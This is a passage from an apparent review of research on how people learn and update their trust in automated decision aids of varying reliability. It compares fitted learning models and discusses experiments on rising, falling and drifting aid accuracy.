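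The learning rate determines both how quickly a person's estimate catches up after a change and how much it varies when reliability is constant. After a sudden change, a person with a rate of 0.03 needs about 23 outcomes to close half of the gap to the new level, while someone with a rate of 0.35 needs about two. If the aid's reliability stays at 75% and its errors are random, the estimates vary around 75% with standard deviations of 5 points for the first person and 20 points for the second. The first person's estimate is about as steady as an average of the last 66 outcomes, and the second person's is about as steady as an average of the last five. No single rate gives both a short lag and a steady estimate, and during a continuous drift, an estimate with any fixed rate trails the aid's actual reliability.

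The *two-rate delta rule* gets around this with two running estimates, one slow (*s*) and one fast (*f*), which start at the same value. The user reports the slow one unless the two differ by more than a threshold *T*:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} f_t & \text{if } |f_t - s_t| > T \\ s_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A large difference between the fast and slow estimates suggests that something has recently changed, because the fast one depends mostly on the last few outcomes and the slow one on a much longer record.

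Suppose a participant in Experiment 3 has seen the aid classify 36 of the first 40 vessels correctly. If she is a counter with *p* = 9 and *q* = 1, her estimate is 45/50, or 90%. Suppose the other rules also give 90% at this point, and the aid then gets the next six vessels wrong, right, wrong, wrong, right and right. In the table, the single delta rule has a rate of 0.1, and the two-rate rule has rates of 0.03 and 0.35 and a threshold of 30 points.

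| Outcome | Counting | Delta rule | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Difference | Two-rate report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0 | 90.0% |
| Wrong | 88.2% | 81.0% | 87.3% | 58.5% | 28.8 | 87.3% |
| Right | 88.5% | 82.9% | 87.7% | 73.0% | 14.7 | 87.7% |
| Wrong | 86.8% | 74.6% | 85.1% | 47.5% | 37.6 | 47.5% |
| Wrong | 85.2% | 67.1% | 82.5% | 30.9% | 51.6 | 30.9% |
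| Right | 85.5% | 70.4% | 83.0% | 55.1% | 28.0 | 83.0% |
| Right | 85.7% | 73.4% | 83.5% | 70.8% | 12.7 | 83.5% |

After the first error, counting gives 45/51 = 88.2%, the single delta rule gives 0.9 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9) = 81%, and the fast estimate is 0.9 + 0.35 × (0 − 0.9) = 58.5%. The difference between the fast and slow estimates is just under the threshold, so the two-rate report barely moves. The second error pushes the difference over the threshold, and the report falls by 40 points.

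The report then goes from 31% back to 83% after one correct answer. A person is unlikely to do exactly this, and the abrupt threshold is probably best seen as a convenient approximation to a learning rate that rises when the aid behaves unexpectedly. Still, the jumps show that reports can look like sudden changes of mind even when both running estimates change only a little after each outcome.

### Remembering single cases

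Other rules don't use a running estimate. In *memory sampling*, the user answers the question by recalling past experiences. Strickland and colleagues tested three versions of memory sampling.

In one version, the user recalls either a single earlier outcome or the belief they held before the first vessel. They are more likely to recall recent outcomes, with the same declining weights as in the delta rule. Since the aid was either right or wrong about each vessel, each estimate is 100%, 0% or the initial belief, before allowing for imprecision in the response. The average over many estimates is the same as under the delta rule, but the individual answers are much more scattered. In another version, the user recalls either the latest outcome or the average of all outcomes so far.

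In the last version, *contingent sampling*, the user looks for patterns. If the aid has just been right and then wrong, the user recalls earlier occasions with the same sequence and estimates the aid's reliability from what came next.

Gallistel and colleagues (2014), in *The Perception of Probability*, proposed instead that people keep their estimate until it looks wrong. Strickland and colleagues call this the "if it ain't broke" rule. After each outcome, the user checks whether the evidence against the current estimate exceeds a first threshold. If it does not, the estimate stays the same. If it does, the user considers whether the aid's reliability changed at some earlier point, and adds a *change point* there if the evidence for one exceeds a second threshold. If that evidence is too weak, the user reconsiders the previous change point and may remove it. The user then estimates reliability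 by counting only the outcomes since the last change point. The user also learns how often change points occur.

The same six outcomes can illustrate a simplified version. Suppose the user considers only one possible change, just before the first of these vessels, and regards every new level of reliability as equally likely. The user revises the estimate when the evidence for a change reaches 50 to 1. After the first error, the evidence is 5 to 1. The next three outcomes change it to 1.9, then 9.3, then 56 to 1, so the estimate stays at 90% for three vessels and drops to 33% at the fourth. The last two answers are correct and reduce the evidence to about 10 to 1. A user who required slightly more than 56 to 1 would not have revised at all during these six outcomes. Six more correct answers in a row would bring the evidence to about even, and a much longer run would justify removing the change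 point.

Under the delta rule, a user gives old evidence less and less weight, even when the aid is stable. A user who follows Gallistel's rule keeps all of it until a change point, so one error after a long good record has little effect. At a change point, the user drops all earlier evidence.

### Which rule fits the estimates

Strickland and colleagues had data from 260 students and excluded 20 who seemed not to be engaged with the question, for example because they left the slider at 50 more than half the time. For each of the remaining 240, they scored every rule by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), where a lower score is better. A closer fit lowers the score and extra parameters raise it. The two-rate rule has two more parameters than the single delta rule, which adds about 10 points to its score for each person, so it has to fit noticeably better to score equally well.

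The two-rate rule had the best total score in seven of the eight groups. In those seven, the single delta rule was behind by 87 to 449 points, or roughly 3 to 15 points per person with about 30 people in a group. Counting was behind by 376 to 2,645 points. In two groups, the one whose aid stayed at 75% and the one with the small drop, counting fitted worse than a rule with no learning.

The exception was the start-low group, in which the rule of recalling one recent outcome was ahead by 515 points. That lead was largely due to one student with unusual answers, and without that student the two-rate rule came first there too. One student could therefore decide a whole group's result, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the totals.

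The single delta rule failed because participants reacted strongly to the latest outcome but adjusted slowly to a new level of reliability. A learning rate low enough to match the slow adjustment makes the reaction to the latest outcome too small, and a rate high enough to match that reaction makes the adjustment too fast. This is good evidence against a single fixed rate, but weaker evidence for two running estimates with a switch between them, since other rules with a variable rate might do as well.

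Contingent sampling came last in every group, largely because the number of errors per block was fixed. At 90% reliability in Experiment 3, the aid made one error per block, so after that error it was certain to be right for the rest of the block. A user who had learned this pattern would have raised their estimate after an error, but participants lowered theirs. This was reasonable for anyone who had not discovered the pattern, even though it was the wrong direction for predicting the next vessel.

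Giving extra weight to recent errors can be useful in some situations. Strickland and colleagues give the example of an adversarial attack on a decision aid that has long worked well. An operator who weighs all past outcomes equally would take very long to notice the damage, whereas one who gives recent errors more weight would adapt quickly.

People may also distort probabilities when they report them as numbers, regardless of what they have learned. Strickland and colleagues repeated the comparison, correcting for this distortion in the rules that allowed it. The two-rate rule still ranked first, followed by the single delta rule.

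### What the fitted numbers imply

The table gives the average parameters of the two-rate rule in each group. Scatter is the standard deviation of the answers around the rule's prediction.

| Group | Starting estimate | Slow rate | Fast rate | Threshold (points) | Scatter (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, low | 58% | 0.03 | 0.38 | 35 | 14 |
| 1, high | 78% | 0.03 | 0.35 | 31 | 14 |
| 2, start-high | 74% | 0.03 | 0.35 | 30 | 14 |
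| 2, start-low | 67% | 0.01 | 0.44 | 34 | 21 |
| 2, constant | 69% | 0.01 | 0.44 | 31 | 16 |
| 3, large drop | 84% | 0.04 | 0.31 | 29 | 14 |
| 3, medium drop | 80% | 0.02 | 0.11 | 15 | 10 |
| 3, small drop | 77% | 0.01 | 0.21 | 33 | 11 |

With these rates, one error lowers a slow estimate of 90% by 1 to 4 points and a fast one by 10 to 40 points. At a slow rate of 0.03, 30% of the original gap between the estimate and the actual reliability remains after 40 vessels, the length of a phase in Experiment 2. So when reliability switches by 40 points, the slow estimate is still off by about 12 points at the next switch. At a rate of 0.01, it is off by 27 points.

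A large change in reliability is also more likely to trigger a switch to the faster estimate. When the aid fell from 90% to 30%, a typical participant's two estimates would soon differ by more than the 29-point threshold, so the reports would fall quickly. A fall from 90% to 70% is only 20 points, less than the small-drop group's 33-point threshold, so only an unlucky run of errors would trigger a switch. At that group's slow rate of 0.01, a person who started at 90% would still report 83% after 40 vessels with a 70% reliable aid.

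Ordinary lag could explain part of the lasting effect of low reliability. With the parameters of the large-drop group, the slow estimate falls to 41% by the end of the bad phase, then recovers to 81% after 40 good vessels and 88% after 80. Someone whose estimate is still well below 88% at that point must be doing something the rule leaves out, such as giving failures more weight.

The two groups in Experiment 1 had the same instructions and no experience with the aid before the first vessel, yet their fitted starting estimates were 58% and 78%. Strickland and colleagues suggest that the fitted rule slightly exaggerates the difference between the groups on the first vessel. The starting values probably reflect some fast early learning, so they are not a clean measure of what people expected of an unfamiliar aid. In Experiment 3, the experimenters told participants that the aid was 90% reliable,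 but the starting values were still only 77% to 84%. The slider may have contributed, because it always started at 50 and people tend to stay too close to a number they have just seen.

All of these values are averages over people who differed a great deal, so a group average of 0.35 may be close to the rates of very few people in the group. The standard errors of the fast rates are between 0.04 and 0.07. With about 30 people in a group, that implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 in individual rates.

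### People who learn differently, or not at all

For 83% of participants, one of the rules was clearly the best description. The next table shows how these people divided among the rules. It combines the two sampling rules that favour recent outcomes and omits counting and contingent sampling, which never accounted for more than 9% of a group.

| Group | Two-rate | Single delta | Memory sampling | "If it ain't broke" | No learning |
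|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, high | 42% | 15% | 9% | 9% | 21% |
| 1, low | 37% | 15% | 0% | 19% | 30% |
| 2, start-high | 37% | 11% | 7% | 37% | 7% |
| 2, start-low | 22% | 17% | 30% | 13% | 17% |
| 2, constant | 26% | 9% | 43% | 4% | 13% |
| 3, large drop | 17% | 22% | 26% | 17% | 4% |
| 3, medium drop | 48% | 13% | 4% | 9% | 26% |
| 3, small drop | 21% | 5% | 16% | 11% | 47% |

The two-rate rule fitted best in seven of the eight group comparisons, but it was not the best description of a majority of participants in any group. In the start-high group, Gallistel's rule fitted as many people as the two-rate rule did. The people who fitted Gallistel's rule showed little effect of the latest outcome but adjusted to the aid's reliability over time, while those who fitted the two-rate rule reacted strongly to each outcome. The recency sampling rule was the best fit for some participants but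 did not describe them well, and Strickland and colleagues note that its predictions missed trends in their answers.

The share of people with no sign of learning was 4% when reliability dropped to 30%, 26% when it dropped to 50% and 47% when it dropped to 70%. Some of these students may not have been trying, but the BIC also favours the simplest rule for anyone whose estimates moved only a little, and a small drop gives people less reason to change their estimates. In the group whose aid never changed, only 13% showed no learning, and most of the others kept adjusting their estimates.

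### Steps in the mind or on the slider

Gallistel and colleagues designed their rule partly because participants in their experiments changed their estimates in occasional jumps. Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg (2023), in *Further perceptions of probability*, defended the older idea that people learn gradually. One of their arguments is that participants may not have bothered with small corrections, because the response slider in Gallistel's task stayed where they had last left it and only changing an answer took effort.

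Gradual learning could produce steps in the record if people report only large changes. Suppose a person learns by a delta rule with a rate of 0.03, and the aid's reliability falls from 95% to 55%. Her estimate declines smoothly on average, but she moves the slider only when it is at least 10 points from her estimate. She will move it at about the 10th, 23rd and 46th vessels after the drop, so the record shows three abrupt revisions although her estimate was changing throughout. According to Strickland and colleagues, delta rules with one or two rates gave the best account of Gallistel's results once the analysis allowed for this feature of the task.

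Hutchinson's slider reset to 50 before every answer, so keeping an old estimate took as much work as changing it. Strickland and colleagues think this may be why their results favoured delta rules. The reset can also hide real steps. Someone whose estimate stays at 80% has to find 80 on the slider again each time and will sometimes miss by several points. The fitted scatter was 10 to 21 points, enough to obscure a step of ten. But random misses would not explain why estimates were lower just after an error, so at least that part of the trial-by-trial movement must be real.

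People may differ in how often they revise their estimates. *How Do We Update Our Probability Estimates* (2024), a post by Britt Lab, a research group at the University of Waterloo, reports that some people update on essentially every trial, even though this can take much more time and effort, while others rarely update.

In a later paper with the same main title, Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg (2024) conclude that accurate stepwise updating depends on what people know about the task beforehand and on how they have to respond. So the slider does not always cause the steps, but not everyone learns in steps in every task. The Psychonomic Society's feature on this paper, *Probability estimation*, quotes the researchers as hoping for a theory in which people can both summarize their experience as an estimate and test hypotheses about what produces the outcomes. The researchers do not yet know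 how these two abilities interact.

If prior information matters, Hutchinson's participants had little reason to look for change points, because nobody had told them that the aid's reliability might switch from one level to another. A radiologist who knows that her program was updated last night can test for a change at that point, and may reasonably set aside everything she saw of its performance before then.

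Experience may also matter. Participants in Hutchinson's experiments saw at most 160 outcomes, while studies that support Gallistel's rule have usually shown each person thousands. Strickland and colleagues suggest that experts, who are more confident in their estimates, may stop revising them until something notable happens. Heavy workload could have a similar effect, since relying on an old estimate saves a busy operator effort. These experiments did not measure how often that happens, because classifying vessels was the participants' only task.

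All eight rules also assume that the user keeps a single estimate of the aid's reliability. This was appropriate in the experiments, because the aid's errors were unrelated to the kind of vessel. But a doctor may know that a program does badly on patients with particular symptoms and trust it on the rest. If such a program gets worse on one type of case, its overall reliability may hardly change, and a user who keeps separate estimates for different types could notice the decline sooner than one who keeps a single estimate.

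## Does trust follow an improvement as it follows a decline?

The delta rules that best describe the ship-classification estimates give equal weight to successes and failures, so an estimate takes as long to rise from 50% to 90% as to fall from 90% to 50%. But Hutchinson and colleagues found that people who had seen the aid perform badly still gave it lower estimates after it recovered. In an experiment on stated trust, ratings even fell while the aid was improving.

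### An aid that improved from coin-tossing to perfection

Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024) reported that experiment in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, published in *Human Factors*. Ninety-eight online participants played geological analysts judging soil samples by colour. Each sample was a picture of blue and orange squares, split 51 to 49, and participants had to say which colour had more squares. They saw the aid's recommendation for 1.5 seconds and then, after a pause, the picture for 1.2 seconds. They chose a colour while the recommendation was still on the screen.

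After 25 practice trials without the aid, participants completed six blocks of 50 trials. For 53 of them, the aid was correct on 50% of trials in the first block, 60% in the second and so on up to 100%. For the other 45, its accuracy fell from 100% to 50% in the same steps. Participants rated their agreement with the statement "I can trust the automated detection system" on a slider from 0 to 100, once before the first block and then after every ten trials.

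Average trust fell in both groups. People with the declining aid trusted it slightly more during the first block, when it made no errors, and their trust then fell with a delay. Rittenberg and colleagues had expected trust in the improving aid to rise gradually, but it clearly trended downward across the six blocks and did not rise even during the last block, when the aid made no errors.

People in both groups answered more accurately when the aid was more reliable. Those with the improving aid must therefore have used its advice on at least some trials, even as they reported less and less trust in it. The experiment did not record dependence directly, but Holland and two colleagues later did in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*.

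An aid that is right half the time on a two-way choice provides no information, and Rittenberg and colleagues suspected that starting with such an aid had harmed trust in their first experiment. In a second experiment, they gave 49 new participants an aid that was 70% reliable in the first block, then 80%, then 90%, and perfect for the last three. This time trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off.

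The improving group in the first experiment also went from 70% to 100% in its last four blocks. Two groups therefore went through the same 200 trials of improvement, but trust rose in one and fell in the other. The intended difference was that the group in the first experiment had already spent 100 trials with an aid that was 50% and then 60% reliable.

The groups differed in more than starting reliability, because Rittenberg and colleagues recruited the second group separately instead of randomly assigning people to the two starting levels. The new participants were about three years older on average, and fewer of them came from the university's participant pool. In the first block, they trusted their 70% reliable aid less than the earlier group had trusted its 50% reliable one. The aid's higher reliability is unlikely to explain this lower trust, so the two groups probably differed in how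 they approached the task or used the slider. Because the second group started lower on the trust scale, its ratings also had more room to rise.

### What participants could know about the aid

Participants in these two experiments were not told the right answer after each trial. As an earlier section showed, when people can judge an aid only by their own answers, the change they see in its reliability is the actual change multiplied by (2*q* − 1), where *q* is how often they are right alone. Someone who is right 75% of the time and makes independent errors would agree with the aid on 50% of trials in the first block and 75% in the last, so a perfect aid would appear to be wrong on about one picture in four.

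Weak evidence of this kind could explain a slow rise in trust, or one too small to detect. But agreement still goes up as the aid improves, so the lack of feedback alone doesn't explain why trust went down. Participants also saw the recommendation before the picture, so some may never have formed a separate judgement to compare it with, which would have weakened the evidence further.

People in the second experiment answered between 80% and 85% of trials correctly, even in the three blocks when the aid was always right. In those blocks, they must have overruled a correct recommendation on 15% to 20% of trials, and they never found out that they had been wrong.

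Rittenberg and colleagues also found that trust followed reliability more closely in people who were more confident in their own ability. One would expect this if users checked the aid against their own answers, although confident people are not always accurate.

Participants had read in the instructions that the aid's accuracy could vary with local conditions, and before each block they read that they were moving to a new sampling location. They therefore had a reason to look for a change and to judge the aid afresh in every block. Some may instead have taken the trust statement to be about the aid in general, across all the locations so far. That would not explain the falling trust either, since the improving aid's overall record rose from 50% correct after the first block to 75% after the last.

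### The same steps with feedback after every trial

If missing feedback kept trust from rising, telling people the right answer should let it rise. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, repeated the colour task with 80 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The aid's reliability again rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50% over six blocks of 50 trials. Participants first saw the picture, then agreed or disagreed with the aid's recommendation, and then learned the right answer.

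Average trust did not change detectably from block to block in either group, but it was higher throughout in the group that started with the perfect aid. Both groups had the same six levels of reliability in opposite orders, so the order must have made the difference, unless the groups differed by chance. By the last block, the group with more trust was using an aid that was no better than guessing, while the other group's aid was perfect.

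Missing feedback is therefore unlikely to fully explain why trust failed to rise in the first experiment. It may have contributed to the fall, because trust in the improving aid stayed level once people had feedback. Holland and Neyedli similarly conclude that feedback stabilised trust but was not enough to calibrate it. However, the experiments also differed in other ways. The new participants came from a different population, were paid according to their accuracy, and saw the picture before the advice. None of them did the new version of the task without feedback.

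The statistics also warrant some caution. A comparison between two groups with 80 people in total should have about 78 residual degrees of freedom, which reflect the number of independent observations, but Holland and Neyedli report 452. They seem to have treated each person's ratings from different blocks as if they came from different people, which makes a group difference look more certain than it is. In the extreme case, where every person gave the same rating in all six blocks, the correct *F* value would be about 4.8 instead of 28.1, and the *p* value about 0.03 instead of below 0.001.

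The same treatment makes changes between blocks harder to detect, because it leaves the large differences between individuals in the error term. The result "no effect of block" may therefore miss some change in ratings, though it is less likely to miss a large one. If participants had simply reported the aid's overall reliability so far, their ratings would have risen from 50% to 75% with the improving aid and fallen from 100% to 75% with the declining one. The two groups' ratings did not converge in this way.

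### People who could see the errors for themselves

In *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015) had earlier used an aid whose reliability rose from 80% to 95% in five-point steps over successive blocks, or fell in the same steps for some participants. An aid is useful even at 80%, so the experiment could have shown whether trust follows an improvement that starts from a decent level. But according to Rittenberg and colleagues, the paper does not report trust separately for the two directions. Its main finding was that participants with better-calibrated trust hardly performed better or detected more of the aid's failures.

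A study of a simulated face detector suggests the opposite of the soil experiment. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 people three rounds of 30 photographs in which a program had supposedly drawn a box around every human face. The program was 70%, 80% and 90% accurate in the three rounds for one group, 90%, 80% and 70% for another, and 80% throughout for a third. Everyone therefore saw 18 errors in 90 photographs. Most people can tell at a glance whether a box contains a face, so participants could judge nearly every result without being told the answer. The researchers excluded the four people who often failed to tell errors from correct results.

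At the end, participants rated on a five-point scale how the program's accuracy had changed. The improving group's ratings were 1.37 standard deviations above those of the group with constant accuracy, and the declining group's were 0.50 below, so people noticed the improvement at least as well as the decline. The amount of evidence cannot explain the difference, because the improving group saw nine errors in the first round and three in the last, while the declining group saw three and then nine.

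These figures don't yet show that improvement is easier to notice than decline. Both are measured against the constant group, so any bias in that group's answers widens one gap and narrows the other. If people whose program never changed tended to say it had got worse, by a little over 0.4 standard deviations, that bias alone would explain the difference between the two gaps. Furuya and colleagues, whose participants watched a sorting robot, found no clear difference in how soon people noticed rises and falls in reliability.

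Noticing an improvement did not mean trusting the program more. Honeycutt and colleagues asked about trust only once, after the last round, and found no detectable effect of the direction of change. The improving program had just been 90% accurate and the declining one 70%. People should have trusted the improving program more if recent performance mattered most, and less if first impressions did. The two influences may have cancelled out, or people may have judged the program on all 90 photographs together, in which case every version deserved the same rating. With about 50 people for each direction, the study could also have missed a modest difference.

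Half of the participants had to correct the program's boxes, and the researchers told them that the program would learn from the corrections. These people trusted the program less and thought it less accurate than those who only marked its output as right or wrong, whether accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that fixing the errors made the errors more memorable. If so, users who help to improve a system by correcting it may find it harder to recognize the improvement.

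### Why failures might count for more

The usual explanation for a difference between rising and falling trust is that people react more strongly to a failure than to a success. In the picture-recognition experiment by Yang and colleagues, participants answered both before and after the aid's suggestion, so good and bad advice can be compared in otherwise identical situations. When both answers were wrong, a correct suggestion raised trust by 1.6 points out of 100 on average and an incorrect one lowered it by 4.2, or 2.6 times as much. When both answers were right, a correct suggestion raised trust by 1.2 points and an incorrect one lowered it by 3.7, or 3.1 times as much.

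Trust also depended on how the advice affected people's answers. It fell most, by 5.0 points, when people switched from a right answer to a wrong one after bad advice, and rose most, by 1.9 points, when they corrected a wrong answer after good advice.

Yu, Conway and colleagues (2017), in *User Trust Dynamics*, found a similar imbalance among 21 people who inspected drinking glasses using a simulated quality monitor. Participants saw the true condition of each glass and rated their trust after every trial, and the researchers rescaled each person's ratings to run from 0 to 1. A single failure lowered trust by 0.17, and three failures in a row lowered it by 0.58. Four successes in a row raised it by only 0.20, and a fifth added almost nothing.

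A small change to the delta rule can express this idea. Let the learning rate be *a* after a success and *b* after a failure, and let *r* be the current estimate. A success then raises the estimate by *a*(1 − *r*), and a failure lowers it by *br*. If the aid's true reliability is *p*, the average change per trial is

$$\Delta r = p\,a\,(1-r) - (1-p)\,b\,r = pa - \big[pa + (1-p)b\big]\,r$$

The estimate stops moving on average when this is zero, which happens at

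$$r^{*} = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

On each trial, the gap between the estimate and this resting level shrinks on average by the fraction *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. If *a* and *b* are equal, the resting level is the true reliability and the estimate approaches it at the same speed whatever that reliability is. If *b* is larger than *a*, the estimate settles below the true reliability for any aid that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. It also moves more slowly when the aid is good, because the failures that cause large corrections are rare.

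If, for example, *a* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.06, the estimate covers half the distance to its new resting level in about 17 trials after the aid drops to 50% reliability, but takes about 34 trials after the aid becomes perfect. The estimate eventually matches the reliability of a perfect aid, but it settles too low for the less reliable ones: at 25% for an aid that is right half the time, 44% for a 70% reliable aid, 57% for an 80% reliable one and 75% for a 90% reliable one.

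The next table applies these rates to the six blocks of the soil experiment, starting from an invented estimate of 75%. The third column is for a user who knows every outcome. The fourth is for a user who is right 75% of the time without the aid and counts every disagreement as the aid's mistake.

| Block | Improving aid | Estimate, outcomes known | Estimate, own answers only | Declining aid | Estimate, outcomes known |
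|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 31% | 31% | 100% | 91% |
| 2 | 60% | 33% | 29% | 90% | 80% |
| 3 | 70% | 42% | 33% | 80% | 63% |
| 4 | 80% | 53% | 37% | 70% | 47% |
| 5 | 90% | 69% | 42% | 60% | 36% |
| 6 | 100% | 89% | 48% | 50% | 26% |

For the declining aid, the calculated estimate resembles the trust that Rittenberg and colleagues observed, rising slightly in the first block, when the aid was perfect, and falling afterwards. For the improving aid, the estimate drops steeply at first because it starts too high, but then climbs for the rest of the experiment, while participants' trust kept falling. If the user has only her own answers to go by, her estimate ends well below its starting point, which is closer to the data, but it also rises from the third block on.

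The explanation still fails with more extreme rates. With *a* = 0.001 and *b* = 0.02, the estimate of the improving aid falls for four blocks, to 24%, and then hardly recovers. But in the second experiment, the same rates lower the estimate from 75% to 46% by the end of the third block, when participants' trust was rising. If the user knows the outcomes, no rates can lower the estimate during the last block, because a perfect aid has no failures.

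### Is the imbalance real?

The measured imbalance may also be weaker evidence of unequal learning rates than it seems. As the previous section showed, even with a single learning rate, an unexpected failure moves a high estimate more than an expected success does. At an estimate of *r*, equal rates make the loss *r*/(1 − *r*) times as large as the gain. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, average trust after the last trial was 57, 74 and 82 in the groups with 70%, 80% and 90% reliable aids, or about 71 overall. If one treats this overall average as a probability, equal rates predict a ratio of 2.4. The observed ratios of 2.6 and 3.1 then imply that *b* is only 1.1 to 1.3 times as large as *a*.

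This is only a rough check, because trust ratings are not probabilities. But it shows that a learner who treats successes and failures alike could still produce the finding that one failure lowers trust as much as several successes raise it. With *b* at 1.3 times *a*, adjusting to a perfect aid would take only about 15% longer than adjusting to one that is right half the time, a difference few experiments could detect.

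The level at which estimates settle when reliability is constant would be better evidence for unequal rates. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect aids. A larger rate for failures would produce this underestimation, but so would too low a starting estimate or overlooked successes. The comparison of learning rules in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* does not test whether the rates differ, because none of its eight rules has separate rates for successes and failures.

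Yang and colleagues did not detect an effect of the aid's reliability on how much people adjusted their trust. Under any delta rule, a success should have raised trust more in the 70% group, whose trust was lower, than in the 90% group. The groups had only about 25 people each, so the study could have missed a difference, but it is also possible that people add and subtract roughly fixed amounts. Trust would then settle only at the ends of the scale, rising if the aid is right often enough for the gains to outweigh the losses and falling otherwise. The gains and losses from the two matched situations would balance if the aid were right 72% to 76% of the time.

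### A threshold near 70%

That range is close to a figure researchers have often quoted for a different reason. In 2007, Wickens and Dixon combined the results of many experiments and concluded that people tend to perform worse with an aid that is less than about 70% reliable than with no aid. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* gives the critical range as 70% to 75%. Rittenberg and colleagues use this threshold to explain why trust rose only in their second experiment, and they recommend that automation be about 70% reliable before people start using it.

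Yu and colleagues concluded that the minimum reliability for maintaining trust probably lies between 70% and 80%. Their participants used four quality monitors for 30 trials each, and average trust declined with the 70% reliable monitor but not with the 80% or 90% reliable ones. They also predicted that an equal number of successes would not restore the trust people lose when a 50% reliable monitor fails. However, no participant saw a monitor improve or decline, because the experimenters introduced each one as a different system.

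Both the usual delta rule and the version with unequal rates can produce such a pattern without assuming that any level of reliability is special. Trust in the three imperfect monitors started at about 0.6 on the rescaled range. With *a* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.06, an estimate that starts at 60% will fall towards 44% for the 70% reliable monitor, stay near 57% for the 80% reliable one and rise towards 75% for the 90% reliable one. With equal rates, the dividing line would be a reliability of 60%. In both cases, the apparent threshold is the reliability at which trust would settle at its starting level, so it would be higher for people who expected more of the monitor.

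The threshold explains the soil experiments only if it applies to first impressions. In the first experiment, the improving aid was at least 70% reliable for four of the six blocks, but trust kept falling. Rittenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold cannot simply be a level that the aid reaches later. Starting at 70% did not protect trust immediately either, because trust also fell during the first block of the second experiment. Holland and Neyedli had no group that started at 70%, so their study does not show whether feedback would change the result for an aid that was useful from the beginning.

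An aid's usefulness also depends on the user's skill. A 65% reliable aid can help someone who is right 55% of the time alone, while a 75% reliable aid can mislead an expert. If usefulness determines whether trust can grow, more skilled users should need a more reliable aid before their trust grows. None of these experiments varied the aid's reliability and the user's skill separately.

### Users who stop checking

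A poor start could have a lasting effect if users give up on the aid. *Most people dont trust automation*, a Dalhousie University blog post giving the researchers' account of the soil experiment, suggests that people with a very faulty aid soon learn that their own judgement is better and become less likely to check what it recommends. Without feedback, they then cannot find out that it has improved. Lee and See made a similar point about operators who switch a controller off and so never see it recover.

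This predicts that an individual's trust will drop and then stay low, not fall steadily over 300 trials. But if people give up on the aid at different times and never come back, the group average will fall gradually. People would also keep finding reasons to give up, because without feedback even a perfect aid seems wrong whenever they disagree with it. A plot of each participant's ratings could show whether this happened. Users do seem to differ in this respect, since *Do I Trust a Machine?*, by Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues, reports notable differences between two groups of users of a simulated quality monitor.

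Participants' answers became more accurate as the aid improved, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation that most of them ignored it after the first block or two. Participants who kept using the aid could account for some of the increase, and practice at the task may have added to it. In the feedback experiment, participants had to agree or disagree with every recommendation and then learned the answer. They could hardly avoid the evidence that the aid had improved, but their trust still did not rise detectably.

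A milder version, in which people keep checking but revise their opinion less and less, may fit that experiment better. Yu and colleagues found that failures lowered trust less towards the end of the 30 trials than at the beginning, which they call the inertia of trust. Part of this effect could be arithmetical, because trust that has already fallen has less room to fall further. Inertia gives the user's first experiences more influence on trust, and the people who started with a perfect aid in the feedback experiment did trust it more throughout.

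### Disappointment and other reasons for a general decline

Trust could also have fallen for reasons unrelated to whether the aid was improving or declining. People often expect automation to be nearly perfect, which researchers call the *perfect automation schema*, so any aid that makes errors will disappoint them. This would explain why trust fell early with both the 50% and the 70% reliable aids, and why it held up at first when the aid began without errors. But the disappointment should have been greatest in the first block, when the improving aid was least reliable, and should have faded as errors became rarer.

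People with high expectations of automation still seem to recognise when it improves. In *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014), 225 people searched 200 X-ray images of luggage for weapons with an aid whose reliability varied. Those who expected automation to be trustworthy were more sensitive to both increases and decreases in its reliability, which suggests that high expectations do not only make people react more strongly to declines.

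The difference between people with high and low expectations disappeared when the experimenters influenced what participants thought caused the aid's errors. The paper concludes that blaming errors on something outside the aid helps users understand when it will be more or less reliable, and that this may lead to more appropriate trust. In the soil experiment, the instructions mentioned environmental and soil conditions, so participants had an outside cause available from the start, but their trust in the improving aid still did not rise.

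Tedium may also have lowered trust, since participants worked through three hundred nearly balanced pictures with no sign of how well they were doing. However, trust in the second experiment levelled off over the last three blocks, which counts against a large effect of tedium. The soil experiments cannot separate a general decline in trust from a response to the aid, because no group had an aid whose reliability stayed constant. An aid that was 75% reliable throughout would make the same total number of errors as the improving and declining aids. If trust in it also fell, a general decline could explain at least some of the fall in trust in the improving aid, and the improvement might have slowed that decline.

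## Does a slow decline leave trust wrong for longer than a sharp failure?

A slow decline seems more dangerous than a sudden failure because it is harder to notice. "More dangerous" could mean that the user's estimate of reliability stays wrong for longer, that it is further from the truth at a given moment, or that its total error over the whole period is larger. A slow decline can be worse by one of these measures and better by another.

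Suppose again that the radiologist's program falls from 90% to 70% reliability, either between one image and the next or by a tenth of a point per image over 200 images. If she corrects her estimate by a small fixed fraction of the error after each outcome, the gradual decline leaves her wrong for longer but by much less, and her error summed over all images is the same in both cases. The gradual decline produces a larger total if she learns slowly by default and speeds up only after a large surprise.

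### How soon the evidence arrives

With the sudden fall, an ideal observer who sees every outcome needs about 30 images to reach 100-to-1 evidence. For the drift, suppose the observer knows when the decline would have begun and exactly how it would proceed. Image *t* then adds the following evidence on average, where *r*ₜ is the program's reliability at that point:

$$D_t = r_t \ln\frac{r_t}{0.9} + (1-r_t)\ln\frac{1-r_t}{0.1}$$

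During the slow decline, the early images add almost no evidence that reliability has changed. By the tenth image, reliability has fallen by one percentage point, and that image provides less than 1/250 of the evidence that an image provides after the sudden fall. The total evidence reaches ln 100 at about image 147, when reliability has fallen to 75.3%.

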